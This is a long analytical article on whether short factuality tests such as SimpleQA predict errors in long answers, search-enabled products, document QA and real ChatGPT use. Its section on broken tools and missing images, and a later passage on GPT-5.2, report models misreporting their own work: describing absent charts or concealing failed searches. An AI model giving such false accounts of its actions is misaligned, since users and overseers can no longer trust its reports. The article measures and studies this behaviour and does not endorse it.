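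Results from a training study, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), suggest that errors cluster strongly in some answers. On LongFact prompts, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 22.6 claims per answer, of which 89.9% were right. If errors were independent, about 9% of its answers would be error-free (0.899^22.6), but 38% were. For MiMo-7B, another small model, the formula gives 2%, but the actual figure was 32%. Part of the gap may arise because answers vary in length and because an answer with no claims counts as correct.

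Even if a short factuality test perfectly predicted the share of a model's claims that are wrong, it would not give the share of answers that contain an error, because that share also depends on how much the model writes and how its errors are spread across topics.

### Response length and running out of facts

The share of claims that are wrong may also rise with length. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Factual precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. The checker disagreed with people on 11% of claims, which is more than the error rates it was measuring, so these percentages are uncertain. The downward trend is more trustworthy because the same checker judged the answers at every length.

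They tested three explanations. One was that early errors lead to later ones. Within each biography, the correlation between errors in consecutive claims was only about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart. They also put an error into the first sentence, for instance by changing a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The second sentence was 91.5% accurate, compared with 92.0% without the added error. Everything after the first sentence was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8%, so the error did not spread.

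Another explanation was that a model makes more mistakes after it has written a lot of text. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a section of about 100 to 450 words on another topic, then a 200-word section on a person's career. The career section stayed about 92.5% accurate however long the first section was.

The researchers favour "facts exhaustion" as the explanation. On this account, a model can fill a short answer with the facts it recalls most reliably, but has to add less reliable ones to a long answer. They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts, and pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Splitting the answer raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and career, for example, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%.

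This is good evidence that asking for more on a single topic lowers precision, but it doesn't directly show that the model was less confident in the extra claims. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* reports that unsupported claims can become more common in long answers without a significant change in how models judge their own claims, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one model.

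The weak correlation between neighbouring errors is compatible with SLAQ's strong streaks, because Zhao and colleagues measured each claim against the average for its own biography. This removes the difference between famous and obscure people, which SLAQ's figures include. We would expect both results if errors cluster by topic and one error seldom causes the next. Running out of well-known facts can't explain why accuracy falls at later positions in SLAQ, because its queries dictate the facts and the model can't give its best-known ones first.

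If models make more errors in long answers mainly because they run out of facts they know, the value of a short factuality test should depend on how long users want answers to be. Even a model with modest knowledge can fill a paragraph with things it knows, but over several pages it runs out sooner than a more knowledgeable model, so recall scores should matter more for long answers. None of these experiments tested this across models.

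### Training on one format and testing on the other

If training a model to make fewer factual errors in short answers always reduced errors in long ones too, a better SimpleQA score would be a good sign for the product. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. A short answer scored 1 point if it was right, 0.1 if it was a refusal and 0 if it was wrong, so guessing had a higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right was above 10%. A long answer scored 1 point only if every claim in it was supported, with small deductions for bad formatting or too little information.

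| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | LongFact, claims right | LongFact, claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 2.7% | 70.6% | 89.9% | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 1.8% | 13.0% | 97.3% | 14.7 |
| MiMo-7B, before | 1.9% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 23.3 |
| MiMo-7B, after | 2.2% | 14.2% | 91.2% | 15.9 |

Errors fell in both formats, but both models trained on short and long answers together, so the experiment can't show whether gains in one format carry over to the other. The models also made fewer claims. Qwen's wrong claims per LongFact answer fell from about 2.3 to 0.4, but its correct claims also fell, from about 20 to 14. In a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B only for avoiding unsupported claims. The share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from 21% to 41%, but the score for covering the information the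 question called for fell from 0.46 to 0.33.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, come closer to testing transfer. They trained two Qwen models on real chat prompts, rewarding an answer only if nothing in it contradicted documents from the web. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the model had to give its best guess on every short question, its accuracy barely changed (from 20.2% to 20.6% on one of the two sets), so a short test that reported only accuracy would not have shown the improvement.

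They also tried four other training methods on both models, which gives ten cases in all. Across these ten, the changes in short-answer and long-answer errors have a correlation of 0.86. That correlation comes almost entirely from the two most effective methods. Among the six cases using the other three, it is 0.06. One of those three methods, which rewarded answers that a language model rated highly overall, reduced errors in short answers but increased them in long ones in both models. A large improvement on a short test may therefore indicate real progress in long answers, but a buyer can infer very little from a small one.

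Yang and colleagues also found that training transfers better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B to express doubt about facts the model didn't know, some on short answers and others on an equally large set of long ones. Before training, the model expressed doubt about 2% of unknown facts in short answers and 1% in long ones. Training on short answers raised this to 39% in short answers but only 13% in long ones. Training on long answers raised it to 71% in short answers and 41% in long ones. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. A developer who trains a model to decline SimpleQA-style questions could therefore improve its score considerably with much less effect on the reports it writes.

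Even the copy of Llama trained on long answers had mixed results. Among the claims it still made with confidence, the share that were right rose from 63% to 79% in short answers but fell from 58% to 52% in long ones. It also became too cautious: in short answers, it correctly stated only 61% of the facts it knew, down from 89%.

Whether a model abstains can also depend on the prompt. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model identified none of the unanswerable questions. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a product adds to every conversation.

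## Systems that search, read documents or use tools

A product that can look up facts should rely less on what its model remembers. How much less depends on how often the product searches and what goes wrong when it does.

### Where errors enter

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces web searches on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek from the user's prompt to the finished answer. It uses 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users, along with the responses of one model from each company to the same 1,000 prompts. The table divides the process into seven steps and shows how relevant a closed-book test, such as SimpleQA, is to each.

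| Step | Typical error | Does a closed-book test bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | Trusting a wrong memory | Yes, both through accuracy and through abstention |
| Writing the query | Misunderstanding an unfamiliar term | Slightly |
| Finding sources | Getting unreliable or irrelevant pages | No |
| Reading them | Missing or misreading a passage | No |
| Combining them with memory | Keeping a wrong belief, or adopting a false page's claim | Partly, since it shows how often memory is wrong |
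| Citing | Linking to a page that doesn't support the claim | No |
| Reporting what the tools did | Hiding a failed search | Hardly |

The models differed widely in how often they searched. Of the 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that doesn't search has to rely on memory, much as in a closed-book test, so such a test is relevant to 860 of GPT's answers but only 175 of Claude's. In the donated conversations, searches were much rarer, from 3% of turns on Claude to 6% on ChatGPT. That share has been rising, and in many of the other turns users probably wanted help with tasks like editing, where recall matters little.

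The product's instructions also affect how often a model searches. OpenAI's o4-mini ran searches on 634 prompts with its own product's instructions and on 478 with those written for GPT-5.3-chat. A developer can therefore change how much a product relies on memory without changing the model or its closed-book score.

Searching usually improved factuality. On prompts where GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its answers scored 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.81 when the researchers turned search off. Claude scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41), but that difference is small given that the grader came within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time. All four models scored higher on the prompts they chose not to search for, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they can do without search. But those prompts may have been easier, and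 forcing the models to search on them would help to test that conclusion.

Gaps in a model's knowledge could also lead to bad queries, as in Artificial Analysis' example of a model that doesn't know what MCP stands for. Amani and colleagues found that most new query terms came from the conversation or from earlier search results, and only a small share from the model's memory. This suggests such mistakes are uncommon, though one wrong term can make a search fail.

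The sources a system finds depend heavily on its search engine. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared on Claude. Two products could therefore give different answers even if their models scored the same on closed-book tests.

Systems that search still answer partly from memory. Upwards of 15–20% of the claims had no support in any page that the search returned or the answer cited, and Amani and colleagues suspect that these claims came from memory. On ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citations. A closed-book test may be informative about these unsupported claims, which are also the least accurate part of an answer.

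### SimpleQA's questions in Google Search

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA's questions for *The New York Times*, which published the results in April 2026. A program entered the 4,326 questions into Google and saved the overviews and the passages they cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited passages supported every claim. It ran the test twice, before and after Google moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the main results for both rounds. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

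| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Not fully supported, of correct answers | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

Overviews became more accurate, but readers lost much of their ability to check them, and an accuracy score alone would not have shown that loss.

Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but judged support on everything in the overview. An overview with the right year and one unsupported remark about something else therefore counts as correct but "not fully supported", so the label doesn't mean the answer was a lucky guess. If Gemini 3 writes longer overviews, that alone could explain part of the rise. Gemini may also have read more of a page than the passage it linked to, so some unsupported claims may have had a source. Oumi's human check of HallOumi++ covered only 25 accurate overviews.

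Some of the errors are easy to place among the seven steps. Two were reading errors. Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. It also found the right tourism site for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river. A third error began with the sources. Google answered that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986, citing a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Facebook was the second most common source in the study, and Reddit was the fourth.

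Google replied that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and its questions don't resemble real searches. The wrong answers matter more here than in a closed-book test. If a good overview fails on all of the roughly 3% of questions that are faulty, they account for a third of the 9% that Oumi counted as wrong in February. The faulty questions can't easily explain the change since October, because both rounds used the same questions. Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 points of their scores on Google's cleaned version. But those are presumably closed-book scores, and models make so many real errors in closed-book tests that a few faulty questions hardly matter.

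The second objection is right about the error rate, but it isn't clear whether the rate is too high or too low. Many real searches are easier than SimpleQA's questions, but people also search for today's news and for things that no website explains properly, which SimpleQA doesn't cover.

The extrapolation to errors per hour is much weaker than the study itself. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* notes that Google handles over 5 trillion searches a year and infers that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an overview and that overviews fail as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. If a fifth of searches produced an overview and 1% of those were wrong, there would be about 1.1 million errors an hour, which is still a lot but 45 times lower. Oumi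 didn't measure how many searches produce an overview or how often overviews are wrong on ordinary searches.

Search also makes SimpleQA much less useful for comparing models. In OpenAI's results without web search, GPT-4o got 44% of the questions right and gpt-5-thinking got 55%. With search, a version of GPT-4o reached 90% and gpt-5-thinking 95%, and the faulty questions keep scores from going much higher. Researchers need harder tasks to see which systems with search make fewer errors.

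### HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge looks up the source, reading the full text where it can, and counts a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For programming questions, where citations are rare, the score is instead the share of responses that use invented packages or functions.

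Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search:

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

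GPT has a lower average than Claude without search but a higher one with it. A buyer who had compared them only without search would have picked the wrong model for a product with search, though two models are too few to show how often this happens.

Search eliminated most invented sources. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT's still cited a source that didn't support them. For example, one claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" cited a real paper by Wei and colleagues, but according to that paper, SimpleQA excludes such questions.

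Fan and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two models comes partly from their choice of sources. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 88% of decisions about whether a source supports a claim, so small differences between models mean little. An unsupported claim can still be true, so these rates are not comparable with SimpleQA's share of wrong answers.

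In the three subjects with citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn came up again later, and Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details, which would raise the rate even if models didn't build on earlier mistakes. In programming the rate fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to conversations that began with a broad request and narrowed to a specific problem.

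Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real things and others about invented ones. In art and research, where both kinds of question used the same templates, models were more likely to decline questions about invented works and to guess about obscure ones. The researchers suspect that the training text contains just enough about an obscure painting to prompt a guess. Models also declined far more often in this short format than in the long conversations.

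If models decline to answer less often in conversation, a low error rate achieved by declining short questions should not carry over to conversation. The GPT-5 family fits this prediction. The table compares its closed-book SimpleQA results, from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), with its HalluHard rates without search.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, wrong of attempted | HalluHard |
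|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 42% | 64.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 54% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 74% | 85.1% |

The two small models gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than the large one because they declined more than half of the questions, but they had higher hallucination rates on HalluHard. Ranking the three models by SimpleQA accuracy, or by the error rate among attempted questions, gives the same order as HalluHard, but ranking them by the share of all questions answered wrongly does not. Three models would match a given order by chance one time in six, and Fan and colleagues may have run the small models with less reasoning than OpenAI did. Still, the result is a reason to look at error rates among both attempted questions and all questions before applying a short test to a product that seldom declines.

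### Earlier mistakes and conflicting sources

HalluHard can't separate the effect of an earlier mistake from the effect of a harder question. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) separated the two effects in an experiment on four open models, reported in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They recorded the wrong answers each model gave from memory to difficult research questions, then asked the same questions again and supplied passages containing the right answer. In some runs, the conversation already included the model's wrong answer.

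The old answer lowered accuracy even when the models could see the evidence. When it appeared as a confident statement by the assistant, accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points for Nvidia's Nemotron. When the user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A mistake that a closed-book test detects can therefore persist after a successful search. But in this experiment the researchers put the mistake into the conversation. A product that searches before answering may never state the mistake, so closed-book errors should matter more in products that answer first and check only when the user objects.

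Finding the right page was often not enough to produce a correct answer. In a comparison of two search agents, Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results per search from five to 20. The share of answer-containing documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). In another test, they put the right page at the top of the first results, and the agents often didn't open it. Giving the agents the decisive passage directly, instead of an unhelpful one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, even with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of attempts and gave no answer. That test had only about 25 questions per model, so these gains are rough estimates.

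The experiment also casts some doubt on whether abstention carries over from memory to search. With no documents, gpt-oss declined 29% of the questions, Google's Gemma 9% and Qwen3.5 2%. With documents on the right topic that lacked the answer, Gemma declined 58%, Qwen3.5 42% and gpt-oss 32%. So gpt-oss went from declining most often of the three to declining least often. Nemotron hardly ever declined in either case. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested each model only on questions it had already answered wrongly, and the runs without documents always included the old answer. Still, a reversal like this would make closed-book abstention rates misleading for systems that search.

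Sources can also contradict each other. Each of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* (2026) has two indirect routes to the true answer and one ordinary-looking document that states a false answer outright. Adding that document greatly reduced the accuracy of strong agents, which often adopted the false answer. A good memory might help an agent suspect the document, but avoiding the error depends more on preferring two pieces of indirect evidence to one direct statement. *DeepStress* (2026) similarly lowers the trustworthiness, relevance and factuality of the documents an agent retrieves, varying each separately.

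SimpleQA's checks screen out most such conflicts, and harder search tests can miss them too. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that two well-known search tests, GAIA and BrowseComp, score only the final answer. An agent can therefore score well on them while ignoring a contradiction or treating several copies of one report as independent evidence.

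### Questions about supplied documents

When a user supplies the documents, the system doesn't have to find sources, but it still has to read them and notice when they lack the answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested this on 35 open models. The test used 172 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Most of these came from running long documents through the models thousands of times, so the sample size for comparing models is still 35.

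Roig filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so every question has a known answer and no language model has to judge the responses. Some questions can be answered from a single document, and others require combining several. Trap questions are about things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model answers anyway.

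With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.2% of the trap questions at its best settings, and the median model fabricated answers to about 25%. With 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models that Roig tested stayed below 10%, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to 72%. The 11 models' fabrication rates at the two lengths have a rank correlation of only 0.33, or 0.71 without GLM 4.6. So even on the same test, how models rank with shorter documents can be a poor guide to how they rank with longer ones.

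Recall of real facts can't help with made-up ones, but models with better recall might still read better. Jackson and colleagues found that closed-book accuracy rises with size among open models, so size can stand in for it. Among the 22 of Roig's models whose names include their size, all from the Llama and Qwen families, size has a rank correlation of 0.87 with finding facts in a single document and 0.61 with not fabricating. A ranking by closed-book accuracy would therefore probably resemble Roig's ranking for finding facts more than the one for fabrication. This evidence is indirect. In the FACTS Leaderboard's direct comparison of memory with grounding in a document, the correlation among commercial models was only 0.28.

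A model that readily declines to answer in one test doesn't seem to do so reliably in another either. Llama 3.1 8B ranked second of 13 models in HalluLens at not describing made-up things from memory. But in Roig's test, it fabricated answers to 40% of the trap questions and ranked 24th of 35.

Roig concludes that finding facts and not inventing them are distinct abilities. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, found 90% of the facts but answered 53% of the trap questions. The two abilities have a rank correlation of 0.80 across all 35 models, but 0.27 among the 15 that found more than 90% of the facts, a drop consistent with range restriction. Skill at finding facts therefore helps distinguish weak models from strong ones on fabrication, but it poorly predicts differences among the strong ones.

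### Broken tools and missing images

A system can also misreport its own work. In a test for the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI disabled the model's browsing tool or made it return error codes, then asked questions that required browsing. In another, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. A third test used programming tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome, such as missing network access. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for instance by describing a chart that wasn't there.

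| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, right | 54% | 55% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 46% | 40% |
| Broken browsing tool, deceptive | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image, deceptive | 87% | 9% |
| Impossible programming task, deceptive | 47% | 17% |

The two models' SimpleQA results predicted only a slight improvement, but deceptive answers fell by more than 80% when a tool was broken and by about 90% when an image was missing. Errors on real ChatGPT prompts with browsing also fell by much more than SimpleQA errors did.

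OpenAI's training explains the large drop. The company gave gpt-5-thinking tasks with broken tools and missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. The tests closely resemble that training, so they may overstate how honest the model is about other kinds of failure. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer, gpt-5-thinking declined 53% and o3 44%, a much smaller gain. Even so, a developer can evidently change how a model reports a failed search while barely changing its closed-book score.

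A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a similar test, which measures how often a model's final message fails to mention that search was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol, but the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna failed only about three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. The improvement therefore varied a lot within one family of models released the same month.

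Users can't work out from ratios like these how often to expect the problem, because a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions that its products include to discourage such behaviour, so the failure rates in ChatGPT should be lower, and the ratio between two models could also differ there.

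## Errors counted in real conversations and real cases

In most of the tests so far, researchers wrote the questions or had a model write them. A better criterion would be the errors a model makes on questions people actually ask. OpenAI has published counts of such errors for several models, using prompts based on ChatGPT conversations. Its GPT-5 system card from August 2025 is especially useful because it also gives SimpleQA results for the same models.

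### Four models with both measures

OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had each model answer them with web browsing on. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the system card, and the other three come from its chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

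| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | ChatGPT prompts, wrong claims | ChatGPT prompts, answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The share of SimpleQA questions a model got wrong correlates at 0.86 with its share of wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts. To see where this figure comes from, take each model's distance from the average on both measures:

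| Model | SimpleQA errors, points from average | Wrong claims, points from average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | −6.25 | −5.43 | 33.9 |
| o3 | −0.25 | 2.78 | −0.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.75 | −0.33 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.75 | 2.98 | 17.1 |

The products add up to 50.1. Dividing this by 57.9, the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together (√(72.75 × 46.09)), gives a correlation of 0.86. All of the correlation comes from the best and worst models on SimpleQA, and the two in the middle lower it slightly.

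Four models are far too few to establish a correlation of 0.86, which would be extraordinary for a hiring test. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n − 3) on a transformed scale. With n = 4, it runs from −0.57 to 0.997, so the data are compatible with anything from a test that tends to rank models backwards to one that is nearly perfect. The interval also assumes that the models are independent, but all four come from one company.

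The correlation is weaker for answers with a major error, at 0.77. It is weaker still when SimpleQA accuracy is used instead of the SimpleQA error rate. Higher accuracy has a correlation of 0.50 with fewer wrong claims and 0.32 with fewer major errors. The main reason is o3, which answered almost as many SimpleQA questions correctly as gpt-5-thinking but had nearly three times its rate of wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts.

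SimpleQA error rates can be a poor guide to choosing between two models. The closest pair, OpenAI's o3 and gpt-5-main, got 46% and 47% of the questions wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. But 22.0% of o3's answers to ChatGPT prompts contained a major error, compared with 11.6% for gpt-5-main. Someone choosing by SimpleQA accuracy alone would have picked o3.

SimpleQA is better at predicting whether each new model improved on the one it replaced. Errors on SimpleQA and on ChatGPT prompts both fell from GPT-4o to its successor, gpt-5-main, and from o3 to its successor, gpt-5-thinking. But the size of the drop on SimpleQA was a poor guide to the size of the drop on ChatGPT prompts. SimpleQA errors fell by 10% in the first case and 13% in the second, while answers with a major error fell by 44% and 78%.

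The two measures of real use also rank GPT-4o and o3 differently. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of wrong claims but fewer answers with a major error, possibly because o3 wrote more. From the figures in the chart, o3 made about 1.1 wrong claims per answer and GPT-4o about 1.0. A difference in how serious their errors were may also have contributed, because the claim-level rate includes minor errors and the answer-level rate doesn't.

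### The automatic fact-checker

The grading model's mistakes affect the error counts used as the criterion. OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

The 25% disagreement between people and the grader does not necessarily make error rates of 5% to 13% meaningless, because the claims in this check were probably not a random sample. Suppose they were, and the grader marked 10% of them as wrong. If people disagreed with it on 25% of claims, at least 15% must be claims that the grader accepted and people rejected. People would then have found more errors than the grader, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's inspection. More likely, the sample contained an unusually large share of doubtful claims,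 in which case the 75% agreement rate doesn't show how often the grader is wrong about ordinary ones.

A grader that makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model can leave the ranking intact and still distort the differences. If p is the true share of wrong claims, s the share of wrong claims that the grader catches and f the share of right claims that it wrongly rejects, then:

measured error rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

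Suppose s is 80% and f is 3%. The measured rates of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3 would correspond to true rates of about 1.9% and 12.6%. o3's true rate would be more than six times gpt-5-thinking's, while its measured rate is less than three times as high, because false alarms make up most of the errors counted against gpt-5-thinking. As models improve, false alarms account for a larger share of the measured rate, so a grader that was accurate enough for GPT-4o may be too inaccurate to compare its successors.

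### Browsing and the deployed product

The models answered SimpleQA from memory but could browse for the ChatGPT prompts, so an obvious explanation for the mismatch between o3 and gpt-5-main is that one used the web better than the other. The system card has no results for the ChatGPT prompts without browsing, so its results can't directly confirm or rule this out.

OpenAI's other tests suggest that browsing isn't the whole explanation. On prompts from LongFact and FActScore, which call for long answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without browsing. On SimpleQA, it made only 13% fewer errors. OpenAI attributes the gain on long answers to training that focused on complex, open-ended questions. A model can improve on these by leaving out details it is unsure of, which it can't do on SimpleQA.

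OpenAI used o3 to grade these long answers, including o3's own. If o3 tended to repeat its own mistakes while checking its answers, or to object to unfamiliar claims from a newer model, the real improvement would be larger than the measured one. Grader bias is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fivefold drop.

A single model can also have different error rates in deployment, depending on whether it browses. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many requests through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products, don't use it. A closed-book score should be more relevant to products that don't use browsing than to ChatGPT.

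ChatGPT users of GPT-5 didn't all get the same model. At its release, a router sent most questions to the fast gpt-5-main and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, and smaller versions answered once users reached their usage limits. If each main model's error rate didn't depend on which questions it received, sending 10% of questions to gpt-5-thinking would give major errors in about 10.9% of answers, and sending half would give 8.2%. OpenAI could therefore change the product's error rate by adjusting the router, without changing either model's SimpleQA score.

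The same system card compares test results with real use for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. A similar comparison would be useful for factual errors. On conversations representative of ChatGPT use, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials that gave some users the new model, OpenAI found that sycophancy in real traffic fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. One pair of models can't validate a test, but the test and the outcome at least concern the same behaviour, and the outcome comes from people using the product. The factuality results come from answers the models produced for the evaluation, using prompts based on real conversations.

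### GPT-5.2 and a changed measure

These error rates are hard to follow over time. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. With browsing, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current events. In the model's launch announcement, OpenAI reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking when the models had a search tool and the maximum reasoning effort. It warned that the models that checked the answers may also have made errors.

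A 30% drop and "on par" sound like different findings, but both can describe a small change in a low rate. The news site Aigazine gives these figures for the system card's production-style prompts:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If these figures are right, GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-5, and part of GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-5.1 only reversed that increase. The first row also differs greatly from the August figures for gpt-5-thinking, which were 4.5% for wrong claims and 4.8% for answers with a major error. One rate fell by three quarters while the other rose by half, which is unlikely to result from a real change in the model. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it splits answers into claims. Joining the two sets of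 figures into a single series would make a change in measurement look like a change in accuracy.

The December update also reports that OpenAI ran monitors on large samples of real conversations from a trial before the full release. They found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, significantly less than GPT-5.1 and slightly less than GPT-5. Deception here includes invented facts and citations, but also behavior such as false reports of what a tool returned, so the figure isn't a factual error rate.

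In a separate test with missing images, GPT-5.2 at first made up answers more often than earlier models. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict output instructions, such as to give only an integer, which the model followed instead of pointing out that there was no image. GPT-5.2 therefore did worse on this test even though the rate in real traffic improved. Few users probably ask about a missing image and also require an output format that leaves no room to say it is missing.

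### Conversations that users flagged

The system cards for GPT-5.5 and later models report results on a different set of prompts, taken from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. OpenAI removes identifying details and has the new model answer. The prompts cover errors that bothered users enough to report them, but they are unusually hard, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in ordinary use.

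OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

The first figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a 23% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. That is possible on such hard prompts. But OpenAI may instead mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. A modest increase in answer length would then be enough to explain the difference. If GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per answer, 5% of them wrong, and errors were independent, about 64% of its answers would contain an error. If GPT-5.5 got 23% fewer of its claims wrong, or 3.85%, it would need to make about 25 claims per answer for the share of answers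 with an error to fall by only 3%.

GPT-5.5 would then be clearly better for readers who check each claim, but about the same for readers who need a whole answer to be free of errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also measures how often the model repeats the error that the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often, so it must have made other errors in many of the answers where it avoided the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

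### Why flagged errors favour newer models

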